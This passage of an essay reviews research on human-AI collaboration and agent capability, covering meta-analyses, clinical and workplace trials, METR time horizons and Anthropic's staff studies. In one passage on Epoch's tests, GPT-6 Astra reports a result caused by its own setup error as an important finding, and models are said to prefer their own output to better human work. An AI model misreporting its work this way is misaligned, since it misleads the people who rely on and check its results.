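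Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment in which people with AI help did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. The task was to spot fake hotel reviews. People were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent of the time when they saw the AI's verdict, while the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time. The researchers who ran that experiment repeated it with pictures of birds. The AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with its help.

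### The average of many experiments

Both cases are included in a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. To put the results on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues divided each difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, enough to lift an average person past about 74 per cent of unaided people. But they scored 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone (95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so on the measured results, using only the better of the two would have been the better choice on average.

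The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. Where people were better, as with the birds, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, as with the hotel reviews, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's contribution, so the analysis largely tests the approval step. Showing people the AI's confidence or its reasons made no measurable difference.

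The type of task mattered too. The combination lost 0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options and gained 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. Only 34 results came from creation tasks, however, and the gain could be due to chance. Someone writing or drawing can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI, whereas in most of the decision tasks the person and the AI each made the whole decision.

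This made generative AI look promising, because it creates things. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 on their own also showed neither a gain nor a loss. But in *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI alone, with 1,955 results from 420 papers, and found the old pattern. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the results allowed the second comparison, because most experimenters never tested the AI by itself.

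AI agents did nearly all the work on the update, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, too few to rule out an error rate of several per cent. They also included only peer-reviewed papers, and since review is slow, many of the models tested must be well behind current ones.

One finding in the update, that people and AI did better where they divided the work into separate parts, favours delegation. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had fixed such a division in advance, and their results were inconclusive. The newer evidence is broader but still correlational, and experimenters may divide the work mainly when a task divides easily. If dividing the work does help, a programmer may do better by handing over some tasks entirely and keeping others than by checking a suggestion on every line.

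### Doctors and language models

Some medical researchers do test the AI alone, and their results look more like those of the hotel-review experiment than the bird experiment. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4, a language model, scored 76 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with only their usual references scored 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

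*From Tool to Teammate* tested a more carefully planned collaboration. The clinician and a customised GPT each gave an independent diagnosis, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. The 70 clinicians averaged 85 per cent when the AI went first and 82 per cent when it went second, compared with 75 per cent with traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90 per cent. The trial therefore gives no sign that the clinicians improved on the AI's performance, but the difference between its score and their AI-assisted scores was not statistically significant, so it does not show that they worsened it.

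Whether doctors benefit from a model's advice can depend on how it is presented. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology experiment, advice helped overall, but doctors who saw the model's standard answer or a list of possible diagnoses were not reliably more accurate than unaided doctors. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* found much larger gains. After orthopaedic doctors saw suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, accuracy rose from 42 to 69 per cent among mid-ranking doctors and from 59 to 83 per cent among senior ones. A little of this improvement may have come from seeing the same 40 cases a second time.

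Written cases make the model look better than it would in practice, because someone has already examined the patient and chosen which facts to include. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a copilot in conditions closer to a doctor's ordinary work. Doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 65 per cent of simulated consultations without the copilot and 75 per cent with it.

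Doctors also seem to know things that models don't, even where the approval step wastes that knowledge. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups of people and models together were more accurate than groups of either alone, because people and models make different mistakes, which cancel out. The most accurate groups combined several people and several models, which would be expensive for minor illnesses.

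### Conversation instead of a verdict

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) offers the best evidence that people can improve on the results of a model that outperforms them. It analysed data on 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People got 55.5 per cent right alone, and GPT-4o, a 2024 model, got 71 per cent. People using GPT-4o beat both scores, gaining an estimated 24 percentage points over working alone. Even Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that scored only 39 per cent alone, raised people's results by 16 points.

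People improved even on questions the model could not answer alone, so they were not just copying its answers. Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same analysis to an older experiment, in which people saw an AI's advice and an explanation but could not reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. In a conversation, someone who doubts an answer can ask how the model reached it or supply a missing fact. Some people did this better than others, and they were not always the ones who scored highest alone. Those who were good at inferring what information the AI had benefited more from its help.

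The table shows these results alongside the earlier ones. The combined scores in the last two rows are approximate because each is the sum of the estimated gain and the average for people alone.

| Task | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 69% | 73% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 90% | 73% |
| Diagnosis, 50 doctors, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 16 points above doctors alone |
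| Diagnosis, 70 clinicians, customised GPT | 75% | 82–85% | 90% |
| Multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o | 55.5% | About 80% | 71% |
| Multiple-choice questions, Llama-3.1-8B | 55.5% | About 72% | 39% |

Answering multiple-choice questions is not much like doing a job. GPT-4o also got 29 per cent of the questions wrong, so people had room to improve on its score. They would have much less room with a model that got only 2 per cent wrong.

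### Workers with and without help

The best-known workplace studies have no AI-alone group. They show whether a tool helps workers, and which workers it helps most.

In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support workers at a large software company as it introduced an assistant based on a GPT model from before ChatGPT. The assistant read each chat and suggested replies, which the worker could edit or ignore. Workers got access at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Workers with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour. The less skilled and less experienced gained about 30 per cent, and assisted workers with two months' experience did as well as unassisted workers with more than six. The best workers became slightly faster,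 but the quality of their conversations fell a little.

When the software failed and made no suggestions, people who had been using it still did better than before they had it, so they had apparently learned from it. This is close to what the critics wanted from augmentation. But the assistant's good suggestions were probably based on the work of the most skilled staff, who followed its suggestions more and more even as the quality of their own work slipped. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked whether firms should pay workers for supplying such examples, and warned that firms might later build systems that replace support staff altogether.

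AI's effects on weak and strong staff differed more at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. In the field experiment reported in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), response times fell by about 12 per cent in the lowest fifth of support workers and rose by about 9 per cent in the top fifth. Customers of the top fifth were also 3.5 percentage points more likely to come back within ten minutes, which suggests that the first answer had not solved their problem.

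*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines randomised trials of GitHub Copilot at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer, with 4,867 developers. The trials took place in 2022 and 2023, when Copilot mainly completed code as people typed. Developers who used it finished 26 per cent more tasks a week, but the standard error is about 10 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 46 per cent.

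Each trial had problems. At Microsoft, only 8.5 per cent of the developers with access signed up in the first two weeks, and the company ended the trial early because developers without access were asking for Copilot too. Accenture's trial had only 320 participants. At the manufacturer, some teams got Copilot just six weeks before others, which left little time to see a difference.

### METR's trials with experienced developers

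Cui and colleagues counted each pull request as a finished task. A tool can raise that count without raising output, for example if programmers split their work into smaller pieces. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, avoided this problem by having developers define each task before anyone knew whether they could use AI for it. They ran the trial for METR, which evaluates AI models.

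Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. Each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models in the first half of 2025. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. The developers had expected it to cut their time by 24 per cent, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent. Economics experts had forecast a saving of 39 per cent, and machine learning experts 38 per cent.

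The developers knew their projects extremely well. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for new work. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. They did not claim that AI would slow down other programmers, or that later models would slow down these developers.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. According to METR (2026), the ten developers who returned from the first trial now took 18 per cent less time with AI, and the 47 newcomers took 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals include zero, running from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more for the returning developers, and from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more for the newcomers.

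METR considers even these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in the first trial describes doing much the same. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken.

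The missing tasks and developers are probably those that gain most from AI, so the true speed-up is likely to be larger than METR's estimate. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* examines how much larger it might be. Its estimate of the overall time saving rises from about 6 per cent to 20 per cent only under assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a high result.

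Developers' own estimates are higher still. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work, perhaps because they remembered how badly developers in the first trial had misjudged their own gains. The refusals show that many programmers now strongly prefer working with AI, but the first trial is a reason not to treat that preference as a measure of productivity.

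### An AI in place of a colleague

In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues compared help from AI with help from a second person. They asked 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble to spend a day in mid-2024 on real business problems, such as the need for a new product or package. Some worked alone and others in pairs, with or without an assistant based on GPT-4. Experts then graded the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

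Compared with individuals working without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI scored 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI scored 0.39 higher. Among people using AI, a second person therefore added only 0.02, although the margins of error are too wide to rule out a real benefit. Each pair had one researcher and one commercial employee. Without AI, researchers leaned towards technical proposals and commercial staff towards commercial ones, while people with AI wrote more balanced proposals whatever their background.

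Each person with AI did better work, which is clearly augmentation, but a manager could still conclude from it that one person is enough. The AI helped mainly by producing better ideas and helped less with choosing between them, so human judgement kept some of its value there.

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, tested an agent that could act in a shared workspace. In October 2024, the study paired each of 2,234 Americans with either another person or an agent based on GPT-4o. Each pair spent 40 minutes making advertisements for a think tank's report. The agent could chat, write and edit the text, and choose or generate images. Participants learned only afterwards which kind of partner they had.

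People working with an agent delegated 17 per cent more work than people working with another person, and edited the text themselves 73 per cent less. They produced 50 per cent more ads per worker. Since the human teams had two workers each, a person and an agent made about a quarter fewer ads than two people did, with half the human labour. The teams with an agent wrote better text, but their images were worse and their ads more alike. When Ju and Aral ran 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, those from the two kinds of team did about equally well overall.

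The agent could do everything a person could except submit an ad, so every team had to include a human. The researchers did not test an agent that could submit ads itself, or people working alone. The experiment shows that an agent can take a human teammate's place in this kind of work, but it does not show that the agent needs a human teammate.

Most other productivity studies tested tools less like current products. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) points out that the economic literature has mainly tested code completion and chat. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied newer agents, following tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers as the company introduced Claude Code and a command-line version of Copilot early in 2026. They estimated that engineers who adopted either one merged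 24 per cent more pull requests than they otherwise would have. The engineers already had access to the older Copilot, so this gain would be in addition to any from earlier tools. But they chose whether to adopt the agents, which makes the estimate less secure than a trial's, and it relies on counting pull requests, a measure that Becker and colleagues distrusted.

### How a person's contribution runs out

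Some simple arithmetic shows how a person can improve one AI and hold back a better one. Suppose an AI gives the right answer with probability *p*, and a person has the final say. She corrects a share *c* of its mistakes and spoils a share *s* of its right answers. Together they beat the AI alone if

(1 − *p*)*c* > *ps*.

Suppose a person reviewing an AI's answers corrects half of its mistakes and spoils one right answer in ten. If the AI is right 73 per cent of the time, she adds 13.5 points and loses 7.3, so together they score about 79 per cent. If a new model is right 95 per cent of the time, she adds 2.5 points and loses 9.5, so together they score 88 per cent, which is worse than the AI alone. To improve on the new model while still correcting half of its mistakes, she would have to spoil fewer than about one right answer in 38. The new model's mistakes may also be harder to spot. Good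 tests help, because a programmer who can see that a fix works has little reason to reject it.

Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The following year he drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, another leading grandmaster, in a match where both players could consult a chess program. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers. Computer help narrowed the gap between them, much as it did among the support workers.

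In 2005 an online chess tournament allowed any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs with three computers won, ahead of grandmasters with computers of their own. Programs could already beat almost any human player, so going by the average in the meta-analysis, the amateurs should have made their machines play worse. They won because they were very good at comparing the programs' suggestions and making the programs look further into the positions that mattered.

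Mixed teams still won some events in the 2010s, after the turning point that Gwern put at about 2007, so people remained useful for at least ten years after a machine had beaten the world champion. In correspondence chess, players may use programs and take days over a move. Almost every top-level game there is now a draw, which leaves hardly anything for a person to improve.

The precedent applies best to work whose result a machine can check, and less well where someone has to decide what counts as a good result. The rules of chess define winning, but the online shop's agent cannot work out from the code whether the owner wants customers to combine two discounts. Chess players can also see everything relevant to the game on the board, whereas a doctor may notice something about a patient that is in no record. These differences should keep people useful for longer than in chess. But agents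 can ask the owner questions and read the company's files, and the length of task they can finish alone is growing quickly, so the period could be shorter or longer than ten years.

### What the results mean for the value prediction

Weyl and Lanier's claim that human teams with AI usually beat AI alone is wrong as a general rule. On average, it was wrong for both the AI of the early 2020s and generative AI. It held for tasks that people did better than AI, but there are fewer of these as models improve. Riedl and Weidmann found that it can also hold for tasks the AI does better, if people can question the AI. That finding is more encouraging for products that invite conversation than for those in which a person only clicks to approve.

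Brynjolfsson's prediction is much harder to test with controlled experiments, because it concerns new goods and new kinds of work. Experimenters usually set the task in advance so that they can score the results, which leaves participants no room to invent a different one. The Procter & Gamble study comes closest to testing the prediction, since its participants had to think up something new, but the company chose the problems.

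Setting the task in advance also removes much of what people still do when they work with agents. Users made most of the planning decisions in Anthropic's logs, but in an experiment the researchers have already made them. In most of these studies, a programmer would get no credit for realising that the shop would be better off without discount codes.

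## Capability tests: what agents can do alone

The critics doubted, to varying degrees, that AI could soon do whole jobs without people. Researchers can test this by giving an agent a task, letting it work alone and grading the result. Their findings depend heavily on which tasks they choose.

### Task length in human hours

METR, which ran the trials with experienced programmers, rates the difficulty of a task by how long a person needs for it, a method explained in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to work through more than a hundred tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results to find the model's time horizon, which is the task length at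 which the agent has an even chance of success. The horizon is measured in human working time, and agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people.

The curve has roughly this form, where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls off:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. At 80 per cent success the figure was 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. These two figures imply that *k* is about 0.8, so GPT-5 would succeed about a quarter of the time on a task four times as long as its horizon.

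| Reported | Model | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Best public model | About 1 hour |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| November 2026 | Best public model, on new tasks | Up to 27 hours |

The last figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which estimates that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months implies a doubling every 4.2 months, but the one-hour and 27-hour figures come from different sets of tasks.

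METR needed new tasks because the old ones had become almost too easy for agents. When METR (2026) enlarged the set in January, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and the other 26 times were estimates. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had guessed in January that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but decided in March, after seeing the Opus 4.6 result, that this was much too cautious. The November figure was close to the original guess. One measurement near the limit of a test's range is weak evidence of the speed of progress, although the general direction is not in doubt.

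### What 27 hours leaves out

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that nobody has written down. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and much worse when graders judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. It also found that horizons grew similarly in other fields but differed greatly in length, and it expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

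The people METR times are also new to the material. The online shop's programmer knows why the refund page rounds the way it does, and might fix a problem in 40 minutes that would take a contractor two hours. An agent with a 27-hour horizon can therefore succeed half the time on tasks that would take a new contractor about half a week, but the shop's programmer may need much less time for the same tasks.

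Many employers need agents to succeed more than half the time. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short. Extending GPT-5's curve to 99 per cent gives a horizon of about half a minute. If the curve kept the same shape as the 50 per cent horizon grew to 27 hours, the agent would reach 80 per cent success on tasks of about five hours and 99 per cent on tasks of five or six minutes. Nobody has measured agents in that last range, so the 99 per cent figure only illustrates how much shorter tasks might need to be for an agent to complete them reliably.

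People also fail at long tasks, and METR's averages leave out those failures. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes a different measure, the longest task on which a model is more reliable than the people METR hired. By that measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months by the usual measure over the same period. METR gives the human failure rates little weight because its contractors had weak incentives to persist with long tasks. But Kinniment and colleagues report that models now usually match or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimisation tasks, so at least on those tasks, demanding 99 per cent reliability would hold agents to a standard that people do not meet.

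### Errors and repairs

Why a long task is hard for an agent depends on what happens after a mistake. Suppose the shop moves to a new payment provider, a job of 100 steps, and any uncorrected error ruins the result. If the agent makes an error in a share *e* of steps, and notices and repairs a share *r* of its errors, its chance of finishing is

[1 − *e*(1 − *r*)]^100.

In a 100-step task that fails if any error goes unrepaired, an agent that gets one step in 100 wrong and never notices will finish 37 per cent of the time. An agent that gets one step in 20 wrong but repairs nine errors in ten will finish 61 per cent of the time. If it learns to repair 98 per cent of its errors, it will finish 90 per cent of the time, even if it still gets one step in 20 wrong.

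An agent can repair a mistake only if it has some sign of one. With good tests, the sloppy agent finishes 61 per cent of the time. If it had to move the shop's tax rules, with no tests and no other way to notice a mistake, it would finish less than 1 per cent of the time. The same agent could therefore have a long horizon on work that software can check and a very short one on other work. This is a reason to expect a gap between the two apart from the way developers train models.

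Real agents' failures do not fit the formula, which assumes that errors strike at random and are never repaired. Under that formula, an agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing a task that takes people two hours would have only a 6 per cent chance of completing an eight-hour one, whereas GPT-5's curve implies 25 per cent. Random errors would also make tasks of the same length equally hard for an agent. If it had a 50 per cent chance on each attempt and tried each task six times, it would get the same result every time on only about 3 per cent of tasks. But on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third, according to METR.

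An agent that succeeds half the time overall may be reliable on some kinds of task and almost always fail on others. A user who learns which kinds it does reliably can delegate only those and succeed much more often than the average suggests.

### Easy questions, asked more than once

Agents can also be unreliable on simple tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five of the 18 models tested got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try. The questions come in families of four close variants, and when models had to be right consistently across variants and repeated tries, the same five averaged 86 per cent. The weaker models fell much further. One scored 80 percentage points lower when it had to succeed every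 time than when it had to succeed at least once.

For the best models, some of the drop comes from requiring all four answers to be right. If each answer independently has a 97 per cent chance of being right, all four will be right only about 89 per cent of the time. Kelly and colleagues also built the exam from questions that a leading model had already got wrong, so it does not show how often models fail at easy questions in general.

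The remaining weakness is mainly in visual perception, which accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped much less there than with text. A programmer whose agent works in text files will seldom notice this, but an agent that operates a computer through screenshots has to read one before every click. Even a small error rate in perception then matters a lot, unless the agent detects that it has clicked the wrong thing.

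### Tests closer to paid work

The Remote Labor Index tests whether agents can do freelance work to the standard a client would pay for, using 240 real projects from 23 fields. At its launch in 2025, the best agent completed six projects (2.5 per cent) and GPT-5 completed four (1.7 per cent). About 46 per cent of the failures were work below a professional standard, and another 36 per cent were incomplete or unusable files. A reader's comment on *We tried to automate Epoch* by Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reports these figures. GPT-5 could do two-hour programming tasks about half the time but almost no freelance projects, which suggests that time horizons in software predicted little about other paid work in 2025. METR's measured horizons have since grown about tenfold, so the launch result is a poor guide to what agents can do now.

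Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tests models on its own employees' work. Hong and colleagues gave models regular staff tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results against a list of what they would require from an employee. In October 2026, the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues counted the tasks as failures because a person would still have had to find and fix what fell short.

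One failure would have been hard to spot from the summary alone. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text, so 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported this as an important finding about what those models could do. The kind of test that catches a negative total in a shop would not have helped, because the experiment ran and produced a result, and somebody had to notice that the result was odd.

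*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models a few weeks later. None met the standard on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65, but they scored about the same on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which should lower the repair rate *r*, since an agent will not fix what it considers good.

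"None on any task" sounds more final than it is, because Epoch removes tasks that models have mastered, so the test will always consist of tasks they fail. Epoch had already dropped basic chart-making after Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on most first tries, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work.

OpenAI has figures on tasks that its researchers delegated in earnest. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the share that agents completed without anyone stepping in:

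| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers delegated different tasks in October than in March, so some of the gain may come from better choices of what to delegate. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) had announced an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is consistent with failing most tasks of four to eight hours if "able" means sometimes able, but a manager would not normally call an intern able to do tasks the intern usually fails.

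In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that popular forecasts greatly exaggerate what agents can do. Naam's ratios imply that agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while extrapolations of METR's trend for the same models give horizons 33 and 41 times as long. METR did not measure these longer horizons, which the extrapolations infer from scores on other benchmarks. Employees may also give agents tasks that nobody could finish as described, whereas METR makes sure its tasks are fair. But vague instructions are part of ordinary work, so an employer should probably plan around the shorter figures at first.

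Projects that would take a person months are too expensive to test repeatedly, which leaves single demonstrations. In May 2026, Google said a team of agents had built an operating system from one prompt, for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, questioned what "one prompt" meant. The prompt was thousands of lines long, and Google had not defined what it counted as human intervention, checked whether the agents copied existing code, or released the code and logs. A prompt that long could contain most of the planning, and users also do most of the planning in Anthropic's logs. The five writers still thought the demonstration added to the evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

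### Proofs of open problems

The clearest evidence against the idea that machines were far from serious intellectual work comes from mathematics. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Kelly and colleagues cite a proof of a more general form of it, written for Lean, a program that checks every step. They also cite formally verified, AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow.

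These results show that AI can contribute ideas that generations of specialists had missed, but they come from a field where errors are unusually easy to detect. According to The Rundown AI, when OpenAI published a batch of mathematical results from an internal model in October, it withdrew three manuscripts a day later because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. Many of the proofs came with versions written for a program that would automatically reject such an error, but there is no comparable way to check a business plan.

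Weyl and Lanier had made an exception for some mathematics, so the proofs weaken their argument less than they weaken a general belief that AI was far from having this ability. People had also posed the problems long before. Mathematicians decide which conjectures are worth prolonged effort, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't show that an AI would have thought to pose the question.

### Whether the gap is widening

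Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will change more slowly and so set the pace of AI's effects. Epoch AI has some evidence of this gap in performance. It found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

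Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, one of these tasks was to design a new test of AI for METR's researchers to judge. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", while those from a year earlier were "clearly below" it. But METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

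This is good evidence that AI is still improving at open-ended work. It neither refutes nor supports Kapoor and his co-authors. Both kinds of performance can improve while the gap between them grows, and there is no way to compare a step from one verbal grade to the next with a doubling in hours. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. One way to settle whether the gap is real would be to have experts grade work by people and by AI, without knowing which was which, on both kinds of task every year, and see whether the AI's work catches up more slowly on the open-ended tasks.

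The distinction between tasks a program can grade and tasks it can't also explains less than it seems to. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models. Both are technical work at the same company, and coding is supposed to be easy for agents. How well a task is specified, how much background it needs and whether the agent can see its own mistakes probably matter as much as whether a program can grade the final answer.

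### How far Jordan was right

In 2018 Jordan judged that human-like general AI was very far off, and that judgement has not held up well. Eight years later, agents complete some programming tasks that would take a skilled person more than a day, and AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. No model yet has the full range of human ability, which may be what Jordan meant. The best ones still miscount coffee mugs and mistake their own errors for discoveries. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and thought it unlikely, though it was uncertain, that the model could fully automate AI research. But Jordan's claim was about how far off such AI was, and AI has come a large part of the way in a short time, so someone who relied on him in 2018 would have been badly unprepared.

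His complaint about imitation has held up better, since AI became very useful without becoming much like a person. Tests that give one agent one task do not bear on his view that the hard problems lie in how people and machines interact.

Weyl and Lanier's "mirage" claim is harder to judge. Agents have not replaced most human judgement, which is where they do worst at both METR and Epoch. But the models are improving at it, so the claim holds for 2026 but looks doubtful as a permanent limit. Brynjolfsson's more modest claim, that whole jobs are very hard to automate, is the safest of the three. Epoch, for example, has handed some of its basic chart-making to agents but kept its designers.

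## Company case studies: people supervising agents

A company that hands part of a job to agents, as Epoch AI did with its charts, must decide what the people in that job will do instead. Anthropic has published the most detailed account of this, based on studies of its own staff in August 2025 and 2026. Over that year, its agents came to run for many more hours than its employees worked.

### Anthropic's staff, a year apart

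For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 records from Claude Code. Respondents said they used Claude in about 60 per cent of their work and were 50 per cent more productive with it. But more than half thought they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work. They gave Claude tasks that were boring, unimportant or easy to check, and mostly kept the design decisions for themselves.

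Some respondents may have taken "fully delegate" to mean no checking at all, while others allowed for a quick look. The survey was not anonymous, and Anthropic employees may have wanted to make Claude look good. That would have led them to report higher figures, so the low figure is fairly believable.

They also estimated that 27 per cent of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. Much of this was small tools, documentation and extra experiments. This is some evidence for Brynjolfsson's view that the value lies in doing new things, although some of the extra work, such as a dashboard nobody had thought worth an afternoon, may have little value.

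In October 2026, Wilmers and colleagues published a study of the whole company. They used employment records, logs of AI use, counts of output in several jobs, a staff survey, Slack messages, calendars, interviewers' notes on job applicants and 17 interviews with employees. By August, agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Park's Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), gives a ratio of 19 to one for the research organisation.

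To calculate the ratio of agent hours to human hours, Wilmers and colleagues included only interactive sessions that employees ran themselves, left out waits of more than 30 minutes, and assumed that everyone works a 40-hour week. They added up the hours of all the agents in a session, so a request that sets ten agents working for an hour counts as ten hours. At 19 to one, each researcher has about 760 agent hours a week, the equivalent of four or five agents running day and night. An hour of an agent's time may produce far more or far less than an hour of a person's, so the ratio shows how much activity people have to supervise but is a poor measure of how much of the company's work agents do. It is also compatible with the 2025 survey, since people can give agents most of the labour and still check nearly all of it.

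Engineers also each made 5.1 times as many commits (saved sets of changes to code) as in December 2025. To separate the effect of agents from other changes at a fast-growing company, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had started using agents with 74 who had not, following the same people over time. The adopters added much more code after they started. But engineers chose when to adopt, and some may have done so because they were about to begin a large project, which would have increased their output anyway. Wilmers and colleagues acknowledged this problem and cautioned that more code is not necessarily better code or better business.

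They also checked quality by comparing code agents wrote with code the same person wrote by hand, in the same month and the same part of the project. People deleted or reversed both kinds equally often. This comparison is better than the one in the Stanford data, where different programmers chose different ways of working. It still counts only faults that somebody noticed, and the deletion measure covers just 90 days.

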